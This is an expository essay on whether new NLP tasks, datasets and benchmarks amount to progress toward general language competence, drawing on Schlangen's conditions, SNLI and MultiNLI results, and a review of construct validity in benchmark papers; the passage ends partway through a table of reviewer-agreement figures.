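# Do new tasks and datasets in natural language processing add up to progress toward general language competence?

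## What is a new-task paper, and what would it be progress toward?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, for example to translate a text, answer questions about it or hold a conversation. Much NLP research over the past decade has followed one pattern. A group of researchers defines a problem, such as answering questions about a photograph, and collects many examples with correct answers. The group publishes the examples with the score of a first, usually simple, system. Other groups soon build systems that score higher. Researchers then turn to a newer problem and repeat the process.

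A new-task paper is one whose main contribution is a new task, dataset or benchmark. Such papers start the cycle that the computational linguist David Schlangen (2020) described in *Targeting the Benchmark*. He observed that researchers usually don't state why this cycle counts as progress, or what it is progress toward. The usual candidate for the long-term goal is general language competence, the whole set of abilities that a competent speaker draws on across tasks and situations.

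### One task, from definition to leaderboard

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), for example, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). A system labels each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", while "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road".

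*Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) defines a language task as a mapping L from inputs to outputs, with natural language on at least one side, that fits a verbal description such as "translate this sentence". A dataset is a finite set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) that represents the task, on the assumption that y = L(x) for every pair. Nobody can write out L for entailment in full, so in practice the examples mostly define the task.

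The task description doesn't settle every decision needed to write the examples. Suppose one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying both sentences to one scene. They showed about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs. The answer key still contains a fair amount of human disagreement. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label. At least three of the five people, including the caption's writer, agreed on 98 percent of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58 percent.

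The researchers set aside 550,152 pairs for training systems, 10,000 for adjusting them during development and 10,000 for the final test. Their metric, the rule for scoring a system's answers, was accuracy, which is the share of test pairs labeled correctly. One baseline, a score for later systems to beat, came from a simple classifier that used features such as sentence length, word overlap and which words occurred together across the two sentences. It reached 78.2 percent, while giving the same answer every time would score about a third. The same classifier scored 99.7 percent on the pairs it had trained on, and this gap is why test examples are kept separate.

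A benchmark is a fixed setup for comparing systems, made up of a task, a dataset and a metric. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* notes that a benchmark with several datasets also needs a way to combine the scores. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their results. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019), organisers often withhold the test data and score the entries themselves so that every system is tested under the same conditions.

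SNLI was itself part of this cycle. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges had posed much the same task since 2005, with fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK, a 2014 dataset, had 4,500 for training. Neural networks needed far more. In the survey by Storks and colleagues, most language inference benchmarks created after 2015 are much larger than their predecessors, and more large ones appeared in 2018 than in any earlier year.

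### How common the practice is

Schlangen did a quick search to support his impression that nearly every other NLP paper introduces a task and a dataset. In the 2018 proceedings of ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences, he found 94 hits for "introduce new dataset", 20 for "introduce new corpus" and 101 for "introduce new task". One paper can produce several hits, and a paper may use such a phrase without making the dataset its main contribution. *Revealing Trends in Datasets from the 2022 ACL and EMNLP Conferences* (2024) counts papers instead and gives a lower figure of 92 papers introducing new datasets at the two conferences in 2022.

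*The Nature of NLP* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted the contributions stated in the abstracts of 28,937 NLP papers published between 1974 and early 2024, and found a steady rise in dataset contributions since the 1990s. In the 1,995 abstracts labelled by hand, however, new tasks made up only 3.6 percent of the stated contributions and new datasets 2.2 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for new methods. That sample includes decades in which hardly anyone introduced new tasks or datasets, so it probably understates their recent share. Even so, "every other paper" looks like an exaggeration.

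The practice has grown since Schlangen wrote. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to help analyse more than 100,000 papers from 22 AI conferences. The share of benchmark papers rose from 10.07 percent in 2022 to 18.16 percent in 2025, although the 2025 data are partial and the conferences also cover fields such as computer vision. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has run a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. NeurIPS reported that 84 percent of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets.

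The growth of conferences multiplies the effect. ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) records 2,296 papers in the main programme and 2,163 in the companion volume, Findings. If a tenth of these papers introduced a dataset, that one conference would add more than 400 new datasets.

### From one model per dataset to one model for most tasks

When SNLI appeared, researchers typically trained a model on a dataset's training examples and tested it on the same dataset's test examples. A model trained on SNLI could only label sentence pairs. Schlangen pointed out that, oddly, the benchmark served as both the teaching material and the exam, whereas an intelligence test examines a person who already functions in the world. A high score was therefore evidence that a certain learning method could pick up the task from these examples, not that a system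 existing independently of the benchmark had a certain ability.

Pretraining changed this arrangement from about 2018. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a very large amount of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction errors. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model still serves mainly one task, but it builds on what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers also began to test one pretrained model on collections of tasks, such as the benchmark GLUE.

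Prompting removes the separate training step. The user describes the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model answers without any change to its parameters. The study by Pramanick and colleagues, which is also a new-task paper, allows a direct comparison of fine-tuning and prompting. Its task is to identify which kinds of contribution, if any, a sentence from an abstract states. The researchers fine-tuned SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific writing, on roughly 1,400 of their labelled abstracts, and it reached an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4-Turbo, a general model from OpenAI, also reached 0.80 with a prompt containing at most five examples. Random labelling scored 0.17.

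GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and the leading models of late 2026 perform most language tasks on request. A single model can translate, summarise, answer questions about long documents, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and hold long conversations. It can also carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. These models still make mistakes, such as giving confident answers to factual questions when "I don't know" would have been correct. But a researcher who wants a system for a typical task of the 2010s no longer has to collect a training set for it.

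This mostly settles whether a machine can learn new tasks. The remaining questions are how much the accumulated datasets contributed to that outcome and whether they can still measure anything. Prompting also makes benchmarks more like ordinary exams, since the model exists before anyone tests it. The comparison holds only if the pretraining text did not include the exam questions with their answers.

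### What language competence could mean

How far off the goal is depends on what "competence" means, and linguists have used the word in quite different ways. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined it as a speaker's knowledge of their language, and distinguished it from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. When a tired speaker loses track of a sentence halfway through, their performance lapses but their knowledge is intact.

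The anthropologist Dell Hymes found this too narrow. He argued that children learn which sentences are grammatical and also when to speak, about what, with whom and in what manner. He called all of this knowledge communicative competence. It includes judging whether an expression is grammatically possible, whether people can process it, whether it suits the context and whether people actually use it.

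*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) makes a more recent division, between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. English speakers use it when they say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", and when they accept "a beautiful five days in New York" although "a days" is wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It relies on abilities that are not specific to language, and the paper examines four areas of it: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a described situation, and social understanding.

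Their evidence for the division comes from the human brain. A network of areas, typically in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and work out cause and effect. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) challenges the inference from brains to a general theory of competence, objecting that the distinction needs more justification and that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not mean that language and thought developed separately. The division is useful for sorting benchmarks either way, since the sorting depends only on what a test demands.

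In April 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had largely mastered formal competence in English, and that much of it was already present in models the size of BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). They judged functional competence to be patchy and often dependent on specialised fine-tuning or added tools. Models have become much stronger since, above all in formal reasoning. The finding about formal competence matters more here. Models acquired that competence largely by predicting words in ordinary text, which no new-task paper had to supply. If competence means knowledge of grammar, then new tasks may have helped to detect progress, but they were not its main cause, and little progress remains to be made in English.

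In the broad sense, general language competence includes Hymes's concerns and both of Mahowald's categories. A task like SNLI is relevant to it, because connecting a soccer game to a sport takes some knowledge of the world. But the task covers very little of that competence, since a reader of two captions does not have to choose when to speak, notice a misunderstanding or persuade anyone. The argument that SNLI still brings the goal closer depends on the abilities a task is supposed to require, and it needs to be examined separately.

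### What it would mean for results to add up

Higher scores on each task are the most modest kind of cumulative progress, and nobody disputes that scores have risen. Schlangen himself called this progress enormous and added that researchers had replaced many flawed datasets with better ones. But a field could get top scores on a thousand tasks with a thousand unrelated systems, each useless outside its own dataset, and be no closer to a system with general language competence.

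A stronger claim is that work on one task improves performance on others. Bowman and colleagues reported a small instance of this when they adapted a neural network trained on SNLI to SICK and got the best result then reported for a neural network on that dataset. SICK poses nearly the same task as SNLI, so the network did not have to generalize far. In 2020 Schlangen saw much less systematic study of what success at one task implies for others than work on improving individual scores.

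Results could also accumulate by becoming comparable on one scale. Researchers could then say how far a system has come overall, and whether 80 percent on one benchmark is a greater achievement than 60 percent on another. Such comparisons are difficult even within a single task. Bowman and colleagues trained and tested the same methods on several entailment datasets, with the labels reduced to entailment and everything else. One classifier scored 72.2 percent on SNLI and 71.4 percent on SICK. Always giving the more common answer scores 66 percent on SNLI and 71 percent on SICK, so the classifier barely improved on a constant guess on SICK. The classifier also beat a cruder method, based on the number of edits that turn one sentence into the other, on both SNLI and SICK, but scored slightly below it on an older dataset, RTE-3, with 61.5 percent to 61.9.

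## Why should success at one task count as progress in language competence?

People want translations and search results, so a better translation system is worth having whatever it implies about language in general. Schlangen calls tasks like translation and search product tasks. In an annotation task, a linguistic theory defines the output, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure, and gives the reason for doing the task. SNLI is a benchmark task. Hardly anyone needs pairs of photo captions sorted into entailments and contradictions, so its value depends on how well it tests one particular ability and nothing else, and on how well it separates learners with more of that ability from learners with less.

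A paper that introduces a benchmark task therefore needs an argument that leads from the task to something larger. Schlangen found that most papers leave this argument implicit, and he reconstructed it along these lines:

1. To do task T well, an agent must have a certain set of capabilities, C_T.
2. Competent speakers have these capabilities too, and rely on them when they use language. If C_L is the full set of a competent speaker's capabilities, then C_T is part of C_L (C_T ⊆ C_L).
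3. Building a model that does T well is a way of modelling the capabilities in C_T.
4. The ultimate goal is to model C_L, so modelling T is progress toward the goal.

By this reasoning, any task that requires an interesting set of capabilities is a good one.

One well-known example of this argument is *VQA*, in which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced visual question answering. A system receives an image and a question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?". They were looking for an "AI-complete" task, meaning one so broad that solving it would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. They wrote that open-ended questions "require a potentially vast set of AI capabilities to answer", from recognising objects to commonsense reasoning, which they illustrated with "Does this person have 20/20 vision?". Schlangen remarks that calling a task "AI-complete" comes close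 to claiming that C_T and C_L are the same set.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English. They argued that a model "must handle phenomena like lexical entailment, quantification, coreference, tense, belief". For example, it has to recognize that a poodle is a dog, tell "all" from "some", and work out what a pronoun refers to. Condoravdi and colleagues had made a more cautious case for the same task in 2003, in a passage that Schlangen quotes. They called the recognition of entailment a necessary but not sufficient criterion for understanding language. On that view, a system that fails the task doesn't understand language, but one that passes might not either.

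The requirement that C_T be part of C_L is very easy to meet. Telling English text from French text takes some knowledge of English words, which competent speakers also have, so a program that does it would count as progress too. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, discusses this mistake under an old name, the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, used it for the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies on a continuum with AI at its end, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey did get slightly closer, but nobody can cover the rest of the distance by climbing, and the same might be true of whatever method solves task T. Schlangen's conditions specify when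 the argument avoids this problem.

### Does the task really need the capability?

A claim about what a task requires usually starts from the task's verbal description. Schlangen calls this the intensional description of the task, and the dataset its extensional description. Researchers turn the verbal description into instructions for the people who write or label the dataset's examples. A model trained on the dataset learns the task only from these examples. So even if the task as described requires some capability, the model needs that capability only if the dataset requires it too.

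Schlangen distinguishes two checks on a dataset. Verifying it means checking that each answer is correct according to the task description. Validating it means arguing that the examples together represent the task well. If an image description dataset contained only pictures of giraffes, each with an accurate description, it would pass verification but fail validation, because it would represent only the task of describing giraffes.

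His other giraffe case is more damaging. The system has to decide whether a sentence is true of an image. By accident, all the sentences that mention giraffes are true and all the others are false. A program can then score 100 percent without receiving any images, by answering "true" whenever it finds a word for giraffes and "false" otherwise. Every label may be correct, so verification wouldn't reveal the problem. The case is invented, but researchers soon found a milder form of it in the real visual question answering data, where systems without access to the images did surprisingly well.

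The blind program shows that this dataset doesn't require vision, but the task still might, and a better dataset might reveal that. It also makes other systems' scores hard to interpret, because a system that does receive the images may be relying on the same word. Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none, because nobody may have looked in the right place.

People would probably do this test differently, by looking at the picture to judge whether the sentence is true of it. Schlangen notes that they might be unable to pick up the statistical pattern even if it would help them. The same test could therefore be good evidence of visual understanding in a person but no evidence of it in a model. Lists of required capabilities generally have this weakness, since they tend to describe how a person would arrive at the answer.

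Agrawal and colleagues were aware of the danger. They criticised an older task, image captioning, because a rough grasp of the scene and statistics about which words follow which were enough to produce reasonable captions. For their own dataset, they told workers to ask questions that require the image. They also told them to imagine a "smart robot" that can name every object in the scene, and to ask questions that would stump it but that any human could easily answer. For a multiple-choice version, they collected answers from people who hadn't seen the image and used them as plausible wrong options. But these precautions apply to one question at a time, and no individual worker can see a shortcut like the giraffe rule, which is a property of the whole collection.

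Williams and colleagues made a similar complaint about SNLI. Its sentences describe concrete visual scenes, so matters of time, belief and possibility are "rare enough to be irrelevant to task performance". These matters are more common in MultiNLI, which draws on ten genres. But whether a model "must" handle tense still depends on how many pairs can't be answered correctly without it. If tense decides the answer in 3 percent of the pairs, a model that ignores tense can still score 97 percent.

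### Is the claim precise enough to be wrong?

The claim "Task T requires the ability to work out the grammatical structure of a sentence" could turn out to be false. For that reason Schlangen, following the philosopher Karl Popper, considers it more valuable than "Task T requires the ability to do task T", which is true of every task and therefore uninformative. But a precise claim needs concepts from a theory of language. In the slides for his 2021 talk on the subject, Schlangen observed that papers tend to use the vocabulary of linguistics and psychology to justify their tasks without adopting any of the theories.

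One of his examples shows what a theory can add. Suppose a text states that a nearly bankrupt company "did not own a car", and the next sentence is "It was on the verge of collapse." Here "it" has to be the company, because the first sentence doesn't introduce a car. If the company did own a car, "it" could be either. Some theories of meaning explain this by assuming that readers keep a record of the things a text has introduced, which is not the same as a list of its nouns. This leads to a testable prediction. Removing the "not" should make the car a possible referent for a model that keeps such a record, but make no difference to one that merely links "it" to the nearest suitable noun. The question about 20/20 vision was meant to require "commonsense reasoning", which leads to no comparable prediction.

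*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) sketches what a reader might need to understand a text: knowledge of the language, knowledge of the world, a mental model of the situation described, and a record of the discourse so far. Schlangen offers this list as one possibility and asks only that anyone who measures understanding state what they take it to consist of. His example is SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE collection of tasks. By June 2023 the best system had scored 91.3 on it, above the estimated human score of 89.8. Most researchers concluded that the benchmark had failed to capture general language understanding, rather than that machines had achieved it. They were probably right, but because nobody had said in advance what general language understanding involved, they could have drawn the same conclusion from any score.

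Names can hide the lack of a definition. Mitchell cites a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who label the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell applies the point to benchmarks named after the skills researchers hope to test, such as GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. High scores on GLUE prompted more headlines about machines that understand language than they would have if the benchmark had a neutral name.

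### Can researchers model one capability at a time?

Even if a task requires a well-defined capability, treating success at it as progress toward general language competence depends on two further assumptions about how that capability relates to everything else. Schlangen calls them separability and exhaustivity.

Separability means that researchers can model the capabilities in C_T apart from the rest of C_L. If they can't, a solution that fits C_T closely may interfere with the other capabilities. In a test sentence that Schlangen takes from SuperGLUE, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam". A reader needs to know how fragile styrofoam is to work out that "it" refers to the table. A pronoun module would fail here without access to such knowledge, but if it contained all of that knowledge, it would hardly be separate from the rest of C_L.

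Exhaustivity means that a task T brings out every aspect of a capability, so that a model of the capability built for T would also work for any other task that needs it. Otherwise, researchers have modelled the capability only "as required by T". For example, a system that can answer "How many bikes are there?" about a photograph can count in some sense, but it may be useless for working out how many people have left the room by the end of a story.

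AI researchers have relied on separability before. In the early 1970s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT planned to build knowledge of many small, simplified domains, or "micro-worlds", and eventually learn how to "knit them together". Schlangen sees the same hope in work on simulated environments for language, and suspects it may be open to the criticisms that Dreyfus and others made of the original project.

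More recent evidence on separability, from inside language models, is mixed. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether models use different circuits for formal and functional competence. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation, generally no more than 5 percent, that can still perform a task when researchers disable or corrupt everything else. The team compared the circuits for five formal tasks and five functional tasks in five models. Circuits for formal tasks shared little with circuits for functional ones, as separability would predict, but the formal circuits also shared little with one another, so there was no single region for grammar. The division did appear when the team measured how well a circuit for one task performs another, because formal circuits did better on other formal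 tasks than on functional ones.

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that scores for vocabulary, grammar and meaning level off at moderate model sizes, whereas factual knowledge keeps growing with size. This suggests that a model can be good at language without knowing many facts, although scores can also level off because a test has become too easy. In any case, both studies examined models that had learned everything together. Partial specialisation inside such a model doesn't show that researchers could have built the parts separately and then joined them.

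### Does what a model learns carry over?

Schlangen's last condition is transferability, which means that what a model learns about a capability from task T must be usable in other tasks that need the same capability. Strictly speaking, this is a property of models, not tasks, because two systems with equal scores on T may differ completely in what they can do on other tasks.

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, defined general linguistic intelligence as the ability to reuse knowledge of a language to adapt to new tasks quickly. They therefore proposed measuring how quickly a model learns a new task as well as how well it eventually performs. The leading models of the time did poorly by this standard. The researchers found that the models had adapted to the quirks of particular question-answering datasets rather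 than learning to answer questions about documents in general.

Benchmarks used to serve as both teaching material and exam, which made such failures hard to see. A teacher who drilled a class on thousands of items from a reading test would ruin the test as a measure of reading. Workers on the same platform wrote MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs under much the same instructions. Keeping the test pairs out of training prevents a model from succeeding by memorising them, but the model can still learn the workers' habits, which are present in both sets. The giraffe rule in the imaginary dataset would likewise work equally well on the training and test items.

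Schlangen argues that a high score on such a benchmark shows only that the dataset contains the information needed for its examples, and that this type of learning algorithm can extract it. If a new design feature raises the score, the feature probably helps the algorithm extract that information. Researchers can conclude that the model has learned the task, and not merely the dataset, only if the model trained on the first dataset also does well on a second one that poses the same task in a different way.

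MultiNLI and SNLI allow such a comparison. Both use the same three labels, but the SNLI workers wrote about photographs and the MultiNLI workers about situations or events described in a text. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the strongest SNLI systems of the day, on MultiNLI. It scored 72.3 percent on test pairs from the genres it had trained on and 72.1 percent on pairs from five unfamiliar genres, so a change of genre made almost no difference. But on SNLI it scored only 60.7 percent, against 86.7 percent for ESIM trained on SNLI itself. That is still far better than always guessing the same label, so the model had learned something about entailment that carried over, but much of what it takes to score 86.7 percent seems to be specific to SNLI. Caption language may account for part of the gap. Still, if the higher score came simply from an ability to recognise entailment, the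 gap should have been much smaller. Other research has tested whether training on one task helps with a different task.

These conditions explain why Schlangen's verdict on the field was mixed. He acknowledged enormous progress in how well models fit datasets and how well datasets fit tasks. But he found that researchers rarely spelled out how tasks relate to capabilities. There was also no theory of whether, or how, language competence divides into capabilities that a system could learn separately and then combine. Without such a theory, the step from "this model does T" to "this is progress toward C_L" was mostly an assumption.

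### The museum of everything

Schlangen asks what would make a benchmark task a good step toward general competence. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the more radical argument that no dataset can stand for a general ability, because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a "Carrot Room" and a room of things that can tickle you, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

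GLUE is one of the two main examples Raji and colleagues use. Its creators informally surveyed colleagues and received 30 proposals for tasks, but eliminated many for practical reasons such as licensing problems, complicated formats, or too little room for systems to improve. Raji and colleagues argue that the remaining tasks neither map the skills that understanding requires nor cover a real variety of ways to use language. The tasks are all in English, and they miss pragmatics (how context shapes what people mean) and the proper handling of negation. They also mix linguistic knowledge, which is fairly self-contained and reusable from one text to the next, with knowledge of the world, which has no limits.

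The paper traces the problem to a method that worked well for a different purpose. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competitors use a public training set and a neutral referee scores their entries. Both are product tasks, so people could check a benchmark against the practical job it was meant to represent. No such job exists for "language understanding", so when researchers applied the framework to general abilities, they lost the check that had made it trustworthy.

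The criticism of GLUE's task selection is convincing, but it doesn't apply to finite tests in general. Several later frameworks are attempts to choose tasks more systematically. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They call for unpublished tasks that isolate each faculty, with results from a broad sample of adults for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* also uses ten domains, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) list 14 domains with 91 subskills.

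These lists supply some of the explicitness that Schlangen found lacking, but they don't settle how to divide competence. Fang and colleagues divide language into two domains, literal meaning and meaning in context. The DeepMind framework has ten faculties, none of them called language, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that these faculties "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another", which makes it harder to design a task that isolates one of them. Fang and colleagues arrange their domains in layers, partly by how early the abilities develop in children, and state that they haven't independently validated the dependencies between them.

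The claim that no finite dataset could measure general language competence is harder to accept. A driving test covers only a few streets on one afternoon, yet it supports a broad conclusion about how someone will drive elsewhere. This works because examiners know roughly which situations drivers face, and people who can handle the tested situations can usually handle similar ones. General language benchmarks meet neither condition. Nobody has an agreed inventory of the situations in which people use language, so a benchmark can't sample them fairly. And the giraffe case shows why a model's success on some items may be weak evidence of its success on others. So a dataset's size matters less than the lack of an account of what it samples, which is Schlangen's complaint. World knowledge is an exception. It is open-ended and keeps changing, so a fixed dataset can't represent it for long.

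Raji and colleagues still recommend benchmarks for concrete, clearly limited tasks. For broader questions about what a system can do, they prefer other methods, such as systematically constructed test items, analysis of a system's errors, and experiments that remove one component of a system to see what changes.

### Does a single general model make the theory unnecessary?

In his 2021 slides, Schlangen asked for better ways to connect tasks with the structure of language competence, or else for "a principled argument for why we needn't care". The way general models are built suggests such an argument. Researchers needed a theory of the parts of competence as long as they expected to build those parts one by one, but developers of a general model don't assemble it from separate solutions for pronouns, negation and counting. If competence can emerge from training as a whole, developers can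 produce it without knowing how it divides into parts.

In *LLMs as Function Approximators* (2024), Schlangen treats a prompt as a way to get a model to compute a particular function from inputs to outputs. The function the model computes, f̂, may not match f*, the one the user had in mind. In his account, the verbal description of a task used to guide only the people who built the dataset, but it is now part of the model's input. A dataset can now serve as a sample for checking how closely f̂ matches f*.

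Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. People infer understanding in one another from behaviour, they write, without looking inside anyone's head to confirm it. They add, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics who require "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" are holding models to the assumptions of their own theories, and that this gets in the way of useful analysis.

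The reply largely succeeds when the goal is to build systems. Separability no longer matters much, because there are no separately built parts to fit together. Exhaustivity doesn't either, because other text and other tasks can supply the uses of a capability that T leaves out. Researchers no longer have to assume transferability, since they can test the same model on the other tasks. But the reply's success also changes the conclusion of the original argument. When a general model does well on T without any training on T's dataset, the score is evidence of progress that came from somewhere other than the work of modelling T. A paper that introduces a new task then contributes a measurement, unless its data also helped to train the model.

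A measurement still has to meet the other conditions. The task must require the capability, and even a general model can take shortcuts. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the *Nature* piece at Daily Nous, gave an extreme example of a shortcut. A large enough table of stored answers could handle any task that works through a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Chen and colleagues have a reasonable answer in the variety of the evidence, because a trick that works on one dataset usually fails on the next, and no single trick explains success at thousands of different tasks. Such varied success is good evidence that a model has broad abilities, but much weaker evidence that a particular benchmark measures the ability in its name.

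Exhaustivity is also a problem here, in a new form. A score on T measures how well the model uses a capability in the way T requires, so any claim about untested uses is a prediction. We base such predictions about people on long experience of which abilities go together. Schlangen gives the example of a model that does equally well on maths questions for ten-year-olds and for seventeen-year-olds. At school, the harder questions build on the easier ones, so we can expect a pupil who answers the harder ones to manage the easier ones too. A model with equal scores might have mastered both levels, or it might reach its answers in a way that makes the school's order of difficulty irrelevant. In the second case, a teacher's experience of what a good mark implies doesn't help predict what else the model can do.

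## Do benchmark papers say what they measure?

Schlangen argued from examples that most papers leave the link between a task and a capability implicit. Later reviews checked many papers for something closely related: whether the authors define what their benchmark measures and give evidence that it does measure this. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers.

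Their subject is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that a benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly. It covers several kinds of evidence. Suppose a benchmark uses questions from a medical licensing exam to measure how well a model gives medical advice:

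- Face validity means that the test looks plausible. Questions about symptoms and treatments have it, but a spelling test of drug names would not.
- Content validity means that the test covers all the important parts of the ability. An exam that asks only for diagnoses leaves out the skill of deciding what to ask the patient next.
- Ecological validity means that the test resembles real use. An exam question sets out the relevant symptoms and a few possible answers, which patients rarely do.
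- Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance. The exam has it if the models that score higher also turn out to be more useful to doctors.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. The exam has it if it ranks models in much the same order as other medical tests do.

Discriminant validity, the counterpart of convergent validity, means that a test's scores agree less with tests of different abilities than with tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no better with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a history quiz, it is hard to justify claiming that either benchmark measures something specifically mathematical.

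### What 445 papers reported

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and NLP, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts and removed papers that didn't create a benchmark, needed audio or video, or had a different main contribution. This left 522 articles, which 29 experts reviewed by hand, accepting 445. One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

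According to the review, 78.2 percent of the papers define the phenomenon they measure. The reviewers considered 47.8 percent of these definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is an example. On these figures, only about 41 percent of the papers give a definition that is widely agreed. (A later passage in the review applies the 47.8 percent to all benchmarks, which would lower that share to about 30 percent.)

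The review found evidence of construct validity in 53.4 percent of the papers, but it accepted weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the paper's design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Stronger evidence was less common. About a third of the papers compared their results with those on similar benchmarks, which bears on convergent validity. Only 23 compared them with results from a more realistic setting, although the reviewers judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic already. Just 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers can't easily tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

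Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's question into a correct database query. About 41 percent relied at least partly on constructed tasks, such as having models read invented conversations and identify what each participant believes. Almost 40 percent chose at least some of their items by convenience sampling, which means taking whatever is easy to get. This can damage content validity in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

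The reviewers found that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition in about 96 percent of cases. The weaknesses were mostly in the definition itself and in the evidence that the task fits it.

### How far to trust the percentages

The keyword search excluded papers that call their contribution a "corpus" or "dataset" and never mention language models. Only 14 of the 2,189 articles it found date from 2018 or 2019, so the review provides almost no evidence about the papers Schlangen was criticising in 2019. It also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review.

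The automated screening probably matters less. Bean and colleagues checked it on 50 articles, nine of which were relevant. The model kept eight of the nine, along with two irrelevant ones. Experts could later remove the irrelevant papers, but they never saw the relevant ones the model had rejected. Nine relevant papers are too few to estimate how many it wrongly rejected overall.

Disagreement between reviewers is a bigger problem. For a random sample of 46 papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently. The team measured their agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

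κ = (Pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases in which the two reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if both had picked answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate, but it conceals large differences:

| Question | Result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper belong in the review? | 445 of 522 | 0.870 |
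| Do the claims fit the paper's own definition? | about 96% | 0.854 |
| Does the paper report human performance? | 32.4% | 0.610 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions | 0.317 |
| Do the authors give evidence of validity? | 53.4% | 0.305 |
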